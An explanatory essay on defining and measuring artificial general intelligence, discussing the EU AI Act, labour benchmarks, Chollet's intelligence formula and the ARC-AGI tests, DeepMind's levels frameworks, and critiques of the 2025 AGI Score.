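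The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model", a term easily confused with AGI, as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition requires neither human-level performance nor autonomy. Many language models on sale in Europe already meet it, and their makers have had duties such as keeping technical documentation since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a number developers can calculate without deciding whether the model is intelligent.

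### Measuring economically valuable work

Two benchmarks from 2025 try to measure how much paid work AI can do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. Each has a brief, the files needed for the work and the finished product a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

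An AI agent receives the brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare its product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues rejected detailed marking schemes because a design could satisfy every item on a list and still look unprofessional. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that the agent completes at least as well as the professional. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or about six projects. That result predates all the leading models of 2026, so it is poor evidence of what agents can do now.

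The Index also reports the money an agent would have earned, and the two measures can differ widely. Half of the projects cost $200 or less. An agent that completed all of those and nothing else would have an automation rate of about 50% but would earn no more than about a sixth of the total fees. A third measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation, is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set. Suppose there are two projects, for which people charge $200 and $1,000, and an agent can do the cheaper one for $5:

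autoflation = 1 − (5 + 1,000) / (200 + 1,000) = 16%

OpenAI's benchmark, GDPval, gives a very different impression. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at the company began with the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. From each sector they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 71% for its GPT-5.2.

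One reason for the gap is the size of the assignment. Mazeika and colleagues describe the GDPval tasks as kinds that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their own projects are complete commissions, and one bad component can make a whole commission unacceptable. If a project has eight parts and an agent does each part acceptably 80% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of finishing the whole project is:

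0.8⁸ = 17%

The sample of work also differs. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of design, audio and video because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already fairly good. Both scores could therefore be accurate, since a model may be able to write most of an architect's letters but not produce a usable set of drawings.

A high score on either benchmark would not be enough to meet the Charter's standard. Both leave out physical work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve dealing with other people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Both benchmarks supply the instructions and materials at the start, whereas a new employee often spends the first weeks learning what the job is and how to do it.

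## Learning efficiency and performance levels, 2019 to 2026

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills. He argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because its developers can raise that skill by adding training data or built-in knowledge.

Developers can give a program skill at a task through built-in knowledge or training data. A company with enough money could store a good reply to every position its chess program is likely to meet, or have the program play millions of practice games. The program might then beat a grandmaster without being able to play draughts. Chess skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess or has time for millions of games, so a strong player must have learnt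 efficiently and could probably have learnt something else instead.

Chollet uses this difference to explain the "AI effect". Whenever a program masters a task that people thought required intelligence, critics say it isn't really thinking, and AI researchers complain that the critics have changed the standard. Chollet sides with the critics. He thinks the intelligence was in the researchers who wrote the chess program, and that only a task that consists of learning a wide range of new tasks can demonstrate intelligence.

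He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure has to allow for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (what it learns from) and the generalization difficulty of each task (how far the test departs from the practice). If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one gains more skill.

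### The formula

Chollet's formula is an average over all the tasks in the chosen range. In words, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

In symbols, a system's intelligence I is:

I = average over tasks T of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value the tester places on the task, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice and feedback that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. If only half of the possible courses succeed, the probabilities add up to 0.5, so an unreliable learner gets a lower score.

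GD, P and E stand for generalization difficulty, priors and experience. Chollet measures all three using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does something, which Legg and Hutter also used. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. P is the share of those bits that the system's initial state already supplies. E adds up the relevant information that the system receives at each step of its training, again as a share of the 100 bits, and ignores anything the system has already absorbed. GD is the share still missing from someone who has both the initial system and the shortest program that fits the practice examples. (Chollet's verbal definition describes the opposite share, but his formula is clear.)

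Generalization difficulty (GD) can be above zero because the simplest rule that fits the training examples may fail on the test. In one of Chollet's examples, a program that labels points on a line learns that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right. Chollet concludes that a system has to keep information it doesn't yet need.

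The made-up systems below reach the same skill at the same task.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57 |
| Veteran | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05 |

Learner's score is about 11 times Veteran's because Veteran started with most of the answer. A system that could already do the task perfectly would have a generalization difficulty of zero and so score zero.

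Chollet's definition of intelligence is awkward as a definition of AGI, because a machine built with the skills to do every existing human job would score close to zero on all of them, yet it could put everyone out of work. Chollet could answer that the machine would fail as soon as somebody invented a new job, which is a good reply if new jobs keep appearing. He also says that his is not the "one true" definition and that he wanted one researchers could act on. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently.

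Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute universal intelligence. The choice of reference machine probably matters less here than in universal intelligence, because it adds or removes some bits from each length instead of multiplying the weights by powers of two. Chollet also accepts that people must choose which tasks to include and how much to value each. He thinks a test of human-like intelligence should give no weight to tasks unrelated to human life.

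### One grid puzzle

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to fit the idea. Each puzzle has about three worked examples, and each example pairs an input grid of coloured cells with an output grid that follows from it by an unstated rule. The test-taker then sees a new input grid and must construct the output grid, including its height and width. Every cell has to be right, and Chollet allowed three attempts.

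In one of his puzzles, a red object moves toward a blue one until they touch. This smaller puzzle works the same way, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
              Input          Output

Example 1     R . . . B      . . . R B

Example 2     . B .          . B .
              . . .          . R .
              . . .          . . .
              . R .          . . .

Test          B . . . R      ?
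```

In both examples, red moves straight toward blue and stops beside it. The first example could also fit the rule "move red three cells to the right", but in the second, red moves two cells up, so neither the distance nor the direction is fixed. In the test, blue is on the left, so the answer is B R followed by three empty cells.

A cruder rule also fits both examples. It moves red to the right if the two share a row, and up if they share a column, until something blocks it. In the test, this rule would leave red against the right-hand edge. A system that used the first rule that fitted the examples could easily get this puzzle wrong.

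The puzzles contain no words or pictures of familiar things. Chollet wanted them to require only knowledge that, according to a theory in developmental psychology, people have from birth or soon after. People expect objects to hold together and to affect each other by contact, and they expect agents to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of small numbers, shapes and distances.

Chollet made 1,000 ARC puzzles, 400 for practice and 600 for evaluation, and kept 200 of the evaluation puzzles private so that developers could not write solutions in advance. At least one of three people with high IQs solved each puzzle. Chollet acknowledged that he had no measure of each puzzle's generalization difficulty and no evidence that ARC scores predicted success at anything else. He thought a machine that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of practical tasks from a few demonstrations,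 but he called this "highly speculative" and compared it with Allen Newell's hopes for chess programs in 1973.

### Three versions in seven years

Machines did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for several years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in its cheaper mode and 87.5% in its more expensive one. OpenAI had trained o3 on about three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which Chollet's rules allow. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark hardly distinguishes them. It asks whether a system that produces the right grid has also learned the rule as a skill it can reuse on closely related puzzles. For example, someone who understands the puzzle above should still be able to solve it if the colours change.

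The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, responded to this progress with harder versions of the benchmark. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, which also uses static grids, rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. This increase is a good reason to distrust arguments based on older results. In June 2026, for example, Aguilera Briones still cited the 24% scored by the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition.

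*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. The survey compares efficiency by cost, whereas Chollet's formula counts only information. He mentioned that a measure could also include computing, time, energy and risk.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The highest initial AI score was 0.50%, after rescoring in April. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

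This version comes closer than the others to measuring what Chollet had in mind, because it counts how many actions a player needs. Each action gives the player some experience of the game, so a player who needs fewer actions has learnt from less experience. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels when run at its maximum reasoning effort and with the more favourable harness. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

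Astra's efficiency in actions does not determine its score on Chollet's formula, which also counts priors. In 2019 he wrote that testers should not use a benchmark of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Language models train on an enormous amount of text before they see a grid, so on a strict reading they should not take the test. A defender could reply that the formula counts only knowledge relevant to the task, and most of what a model knows, such as the plots of novels, is useless in a game with coloured blocks. But its training also covers programming, geometry and puzzles, and nobody has measured how much this helps. ARC results therefore show that recent models can learn from little experience, but not how much of that ability comes from their earlier training.

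### The two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward to its next turn, but its hidden reasoning does not carry over. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier parts of a long session so that they still fit (compaction).

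For each level of reasoning effort, the table gives Astra's score on games that ARC Prize does not publish and the cost of the whole run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
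| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, Astra did better at its lowest effort setting than at its highest without it, and at a lower cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were retained reasoning and compaction. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

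Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher result to the software around Astra. This correctly explains the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, since both tests used the same model. But it is misleading about the progress since March, because the best score had risen by about 62 points on the Standard harness before the adapter added another 37.

Which harness is fairer depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would probably also do worse. The adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing models with people. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

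In another setup, Astra could write and run code. It built separate tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted how patrolling guards would move. The human players had no such help, and ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize would call a system AGI if it could learn everything people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". It does not claim that Astra meets this definition, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that even a near-perfect score would not prove a system is AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. Learning to run a school has none of these, and a player can excel at the games without being able to do it.

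The foundation's definition also does not specify which kind of efficiency "as efficiently" refers to. Astra used fewer actions than people, but people almost certainly still use far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain through one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Chollet's 2019 formula would not count this difference in energy use.

### Levels of AGI

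Google DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI focused on what a system can do and treated learning as only one of the abilities it should have. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. They thought a definition should judge performance instead of inner processes, require both breadth and skill, and leave physical work optional. It should also concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. A machine that could replace every accountant would qualify even if the law required human signatures on accounts. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, even when those are harder to score automatically. Finally, a definition should describe a series of stages instead of a single threshold, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

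The result is a grid with two columns and six rows, including one row for systems that are not AI. The examples date from September 2023, when the original version appeared, or slightly later.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
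| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate, and some are debatable. For example, they rate Watson as only Competent, but its win over two *Jeopardy* champions suggests it was at least Exceptional at that quiz.

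The grid makes it easier to compare definitions, so two people who disagree about whether a model is AGI can find out whether they mean the same level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who thought the models of 2023 were already AGI, were applying the Emerging standard. Morris and colleagues match the labour-replacement standard in OpenAI's Charter with Exceptional AGI, three levels higher. They put several other definitions at Competent, including one by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, who proposed giving an AI system several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

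### How many tasks, and who chooses them

A general system's level is the one it reaches on "most" tasks, but Morris and colleagues did not fix an exact share. If q is the required share, the rule is:

level = the highest level L for which (tasks done at level L or above) / (all tasks) ≥ q

A hypothetical system tested on 100 tasks is Exceptional at 10, Expert at 25, Competent at 30, Emerging at 32 and below Emerging at the other 3. It therefore performs 35 tasks at the Expert level or above, 65 at Competent or above and 97 at Emerging or above.

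| Required share | Rating |
|---|---|
| 30% | Expert AGI |
| 60% | Competent AGI |
| 90% | Emerging AGI |
| 100% | Below Emerging |

The choice of tasks can matter just as much. If the required share is 60%, the system is rated Competent because it does 65 of the 100 tasks at that level or above. If the testers add 20 tasks that it does only at the Emerging level, its share falls to 65 out of 120, or 54%, and its rating drops to Emerging even though the system hasn't changed. A developer could also raise its model's rating by adding tasks that the model does well.

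The paper doesn't list tasks, but calls for a living benchmark, to which people would keep adding tasks, and for a way to agree on the additions. Aguilera Briones objects that the choice and revision of benchmarks remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also has its own models to rate. This doesn't make the grid wrong, but a regulator who wanted to use it would need someone outside the company to choose the tasks.

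Morris and colleagues are also somewhat inconsistent about learning. They call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality in one of their principles, but when they discuss benchmarks they leave open whether any particular task should be compulsory. If learning is one task among 100, a system could fail it completely and still reach a high level, though Chollet would not call such a system intelligent.

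### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's Charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people use a system. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 AI is a tool, such as a grammar checker. At level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, such as summarizing a pile of documents. At level 3 it is a collaborator on equal terms with a person. At level 4 it is an expert that leads the work while a person gives guidance, and at level 5 it is an agent that works alone.

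More capable systems make the higher levels of autonomy possible but not mandatory. A hospital could limit a superhuman diagnostic system to giving second opinions when doctors ask for them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision. It shows how a developer could run one example agent at any of five levels by changing the user's role while keeping the agent's model, tools and surroundings the same.

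Separating autonomy from capability is useful for safety, because the danger from a system depends partly on how much freedom its owners give it. The separation works less well for systems that can't work without help. If an agent loses track of its work after two hours, its owner can supervise it more closely, but leaving it alone for a week won't produce good results. The ability to work unsupervised for a long time is therefore also a capability, and testers would have to include it among the tasks in the grid.

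### The 2026 framework

Google DeepMind published a successor in March 2026, with Morris and Shane Legg again among its authors. Burnell and colleagues still focused on what systems can do and compared them with people, but they replaced the open-ended set of tasks with ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

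Testers would compare the system with people on each faculty separately. The resulting profile sets no required share of tasks and gives no overall level, so a zero for learning would remain visible.

The group of people that systems are compared with also changed. The 2023 grid compares a system that answers questions about contract law with people who have legal skills. The new framework compares it with adults who have at least finished secondary school, most of whom know little contract law, so a mediocre legal model might outperform nearly all of them. The new standard is therefore easier to meet in specialist subjects, but it makes general weaknesses more visible.

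Burnell and colleagues describe what some possible profiles would mean. A system above the human median on all ten faculties, they write, would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This undersells it, because few people are above the median on everything. If the faculties were independent, the share of people who managed it would be:

0.5¹⁰ = 1 / 1,024, or about 0.1%

Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1 in 11. A system with this profile might be only slightly above average in each faculty, but it would be more consistently able than the great majority of the people it was compared with.

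The framework's profile describes what a system can do. It leaves out several other things, including how fast the system works and what it tends to do, such as how readily it takes risks. Speed matters because a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute. Burnell and colleagues also insist that a good profile does not replace testing a system on the actual work it will do.

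So far, all the published profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Learning, which Chollet regards as the essence of intelligence, is therefore one of the faculties that Google DeepMind is least able to measure. Many good tests of the remaining faculties are public, so models may have seen the answers. Burnell and colleagues announced a Kaggle competition to help build new tests. The definition that Hendrycks and colleagues had published five months earlier also divides general intelligence into ten parts, but it came with scores for real models.

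## Objections to the 2025 definition and the replies

Under the 2025 definition, a system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and the total is its AGI Score. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57%. It got the full 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, 6 for hearing, 4 each for vision, working memory and retrieving stored knowledge, and 3 for speed, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

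### Adding up the ten abilities

Other ways of combining the scores give different results. A critic who thinks memory is especially important could double the weight of storage to 20%, leaving 80% for the other nine abilities. Another critic might leave out hearing and speed, because a person who is deaf or slow can still be generally intelligent. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

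| Rule | Calculation for GPT-5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, as published | 57 / 100 | 57% | 27% |
| Memory storage counts double | 57 × 80 / 90 | 51% | 24% |
| Hearing and speed left out | (57 − 6 − 3) / 80 | 60% | 30% |
| Geometric mean | One of the ten scores is 0 | 0% | 0% |

The best reply is that the scoring rule affects only statements about progress, such as "57% of the way", and not what counts as AGI, because the definition requires full marks in all ten areas. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a total can hide a serious failure, and recommend publishing the ten scores beside it.

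"A Definition of AGI" weights the abilities equally to avoid assuming that each matters as much in machines as in people. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on other mental tests well, but this may not be true of AI. That is a sensible reason not to favour reasoning, but it does not explain why the scores should be added. The paper also compares a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, and this comparison fits a geometric mean better than a sum.

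The same problem occurs within each ability. GPT-5 got 6 points for hearing, 4 for transcribing speech and 2 for the quality of its own voice. It got none for telling speech sounds apart, for rhythm or for music.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between adding and multiplying. It uses a family of averages that differ in a single number, p:

average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

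With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Two abilities scored at 100% and 25% have an ordinary average of 62.5%, a geometric mean of 50% and a harmonic mean of 40%. Fourati's coherence score is the average of the results for values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. GPT-5's score is less than half its published total, but it is more than three times GPT-4's, whereas its published total is about twice GPT-4's.

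The formula is undefined for a score of zero when p is negative, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. This is why the paper gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. The result depends on the size of the replacement value. The table shows results recalculated from the published scores, which add up to 57% (Fourati starts from 58%).

| Value used for GPT-5's zero | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
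|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no average below 0) | 57% | 0% | 22% |
| One millionth of full marks | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| One hundredth of full marks | 57% | 39% | 36% |

One hundredth of the marks for memory storage adds a tenth of a point to the published total. No grader could reliably detect such a small difference, yet it would raise the coherence score from 23% to 36%. The coherence score is therefore very sensitive in the range where testers know least.

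Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another version. This is weak evidence, since the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on their difficulty. A model could solve nearly all of them, as the best models had by July 2026, and still have a low coherence score if it stored no memories.

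In a second example, Fourati applies the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averages 72% on them and has a coherence score of 67%. The drop is small because the model's lowest score is 23.4%. But none of the 17 tests whether a model remembers an earlier session, and Fourati acknowledges that no averaging rule can reveal a weakness nobody has tested.

### Tests made for people

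A more basic objection is that the tests in the 2025 definition may lack construct validity for machines. Psychologists developed many of them for people, and a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a machine.

When psychologists compare two groups, they check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people of equal ability are equally likely to get any given score, whichever group they belong to:

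P(score, given ability and group) = P(score, given ability)

An arithmetic problem about cricket may fail this check. Two pupils can be equally good at arithmetic, but the one who knows what an over is will find the problem easier. Researchers usually test whether each question is as closely related to the ability in one group as in the other, and whether it is equally hard for people of the same ability in both groups.

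The 2025 definition includes at least one test that a system could pass without having the ability it is meant to measure. In the Stroop task, people see colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink. Reading the word slows them down. Hendrycks and colleagues require a delay of less than 90 milliseconds as part of their test of naming speed. An image program that had never learned to read would have no delay because the words could not distract it, which has nothing to do with how quickly it names things. The speed tests have a similar problem, since a company could improve a model's reaction time by buying faster chips.

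Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they treat a reasoning puzzle as a direct measure of abstract reasoning and do not infer the machine's overall intelligence from it, a narrower claim that is easier to defend. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. A model's score on pattern puzzles may be good evidence that it will solve more pattern puzzles, but poor evidence that it could run a warehouse. Reynolds gives the example of companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts) because the tools worked from retrieved documents. Researchers later measured hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

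The narrower claim weakens the case for using CHC theory, though, because the theory's broad abilities come from correlations among people's test scores. If machines' scores correlate differently, there is less reason to divide their abilities the same way or to give each ability 10 points.

### Correlations among language models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how language models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a common factor, g, which typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer looked for a similar factor, G, by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but companies had published only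 42% of the possible scores. His main analysis uses 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science.

Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations between pairs were positive and averaged 0.82. On the core set, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. This is partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the factor's share fell to 77%.

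He also found that the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from the next six months. Krakauer thinks this is because companies had stopped building models the same way and begun to specialize. Each group had only seven models, so a few unusual ones could have produced much of the difference. He sees signs of a second factor in later models, but that result depends on four models and he could not confirm it statistically.

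Krakauer's data also allow a partial check of measurement invariance. With four of the benchmarks, each one's weight in the common factor hardly changed as he added newer models. When he included the science benchmark, the weights shifted noticeably, most of all when he added the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. This check compares older models with newer ones, so it cannot show whether the tests work the same way in models and people.

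His results do suggest that machine abilities may divide differently from human ones. After he removed the common factor, school arithmetic correlated with programming (0.53), and competition mathematics with advanced science (0.59). The 2025 definition puts both kinds of mathematics under one ability.

Krakauer also infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others, because most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But this average is almost entirely a product of the method. The common factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. This forces the average correlation close to:

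−1 / (5 − 1) = −0.25

It would come out near that figure even if no skill ever came at the expense of another.

The core benchmarks do not cover hearing or memory of earlier sessions, so the study is only an indirect test of the 2025 definition. For a direct test, researchers would have to give the definition's own tasks to many people and many models. Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for two models, too few to estimate any correlation.

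### Disputes about the human theory

Psychologists also disagree about what the correlations mean in people. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that scores would be correlated without any such energy if each test used many small mental processes and different tests shared some of them. Krakauer describes another theory, in which abilities are correlated because they help each other develop. In both this theory and Thomson's, g summarizes people's scores without causing them. Of the psychologists Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is named after, John Carroll put a general factor at the top of his hierarchy, while John Horn denied that it existed.

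Henning, in *Continual Learning*, objects that CHC theory describes which scores rise and fall together but does not explain why, and makes no testable predictions. He still considers it the most useful summary available and a reasonable basis for a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, though they refer readers to two 2019 articles on its strengths and limitations, including *Deconstructing CHC*.

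The dispute about g hardly affects the AGI Score, which awards no points for a general factor. The boundaries between abilities matter much more, because each broad ability gets 10%. If mathematics and reading and writing were a single ability, GPT-5's two perfect scores would count only once, and its average over nine abilities would be:

(100 + 90 + 70 + 60 + 40 + 40 + 40 + 30 + 0) / 9 = 52%

Hendrycks and colleagues can defend separating mathematics from reading and writing because they are also separate in CHC theory. But they depart from CHC by combining the speed of simple mental work with the speed of reactions, which the theory classifies as separate broad abilities.

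### Search, notes and chains of thought

The definition allows a system to search the internet when answering questions about current affairs, but graders must turn search off when they test long-term memory or hallucinations. Hendrycks and colleagues consider search a capability contortion, their term for using a strength to cover a weakness. A model that looks up every date may not be able to recall any of them reliably, and a public database contains no record of the model's own conversations. They also object to using a very long context window, the text a model can process at once, as a substitute for memory. This takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task lasts for weeks.

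Critics ask why the same objection does not apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A chain of thought also uses a strength in writing to cover a weakness in solving hard problems immediately. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which can use a chain of thought, so some of its 57% score may depend on one. Heavy computation cannot be the difference, because long chains of thought require it too.

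One answer is that a model writes its chain of thought using what it already knows, much as people reason aloud or on paper, while search gives it information that other people wrote down. This is a fair reason to treat search differently, but the rule against "external tools" does not make clear whether a model may consult notes it wrote last week, which are its own work.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as an example of real long-term memory, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training. This suggestion concerns how a machine should remember, but their tests measure only whether it does. A system that uses its notes to recite a limerick two days later therefore does what such a test requires.

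Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Psychologists do forbid notes in memory tests, however, because they want to measure memory. Banning tools is therefore reasonable for diagnosing a weakness, but less so for deciding whether a whole system, as people use it, is AGI. Graders could run the tests with and without tools and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did for its two harnesses.

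The ban on external tools is also hard to apply to a mind made of separate parts. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, wolf-like aliens called tines are each about as intelligent as a wolf, but a pack of four or five exchanges thoughts by sound and forms one person, as intelligent as a human. Engineers might similarly build an AI from four programs that can do little alone but together think as well as a person. If a grader classed one of the programs as an external tool and turned it off, the system would fail, although most people would call the complete system generally intelligent.

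A defender can reply that the four programs always work together, so none of them is external. This is a good reply, but it also applies to a notebook that is built into a chatbot and always on. If the notebook is part of the system, the system's memory score should include it.

The example shows that a machine might be generally intelligent and still score below 100%. Most people would also score below 100%, because full marks for discovering rules require a score at or above the 90th percentile on a set of pattern puzzles.

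### Remembering and learning

Developers who used the definition as a guide would probably start with memory storage, the only ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. Henning warns that storing facts is not yet continual learning, in which a system uses its experience to improve its skills and adapt to a changing world. Researchers have already built neural networks, such as the Neural Turing Machine, that can read from and write to a separate memory. A machine with a perfect memory of this kind could recall everything it had been told without improving at any task.

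The definition's memory tests mostly check whether a system retains information. A grader gives the system a phone number, a short story or a three-step proof and asks about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system must also remember a user's preferences, such as how they sign emails, and apply a cipher or a data-cleaning procedure it was taught earlier. A program that saved all its instructions word for word and looked them up could do much of this. None of the tests checks whether a system does a job better after a month of practice, as an apprentice bookkeeper normally would.

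Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and continual learning as the same problem. The best argument for their view is that a system that can still use a cipher two days later has learned a skill, even if a small one. They also include a card-sorting test in which the system must work out a hidden rule from feedback, then find a new one when the rule changes without warning. This test requires learning, but only within one session, and it is worth a single point.

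A system could score 100% under the 2025 definition without being able to improve through practice. Testing that ability, for example with a month's training in an unfamiliar job, would take much longer than asking for a phone number.

### Grading by hand

People assign the scores by hand, and the definition gives them much clearer instructions for some tests than for others. To earn the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The 3 points for voice depend on whether the system's speech sounds natural and whether it can hold a conversation without long delays or too many interruptions, and two careful graders could easily disagree on both. Henning finds the examples helpful but notes that the paper gives little detail on how its authors scored each ability.

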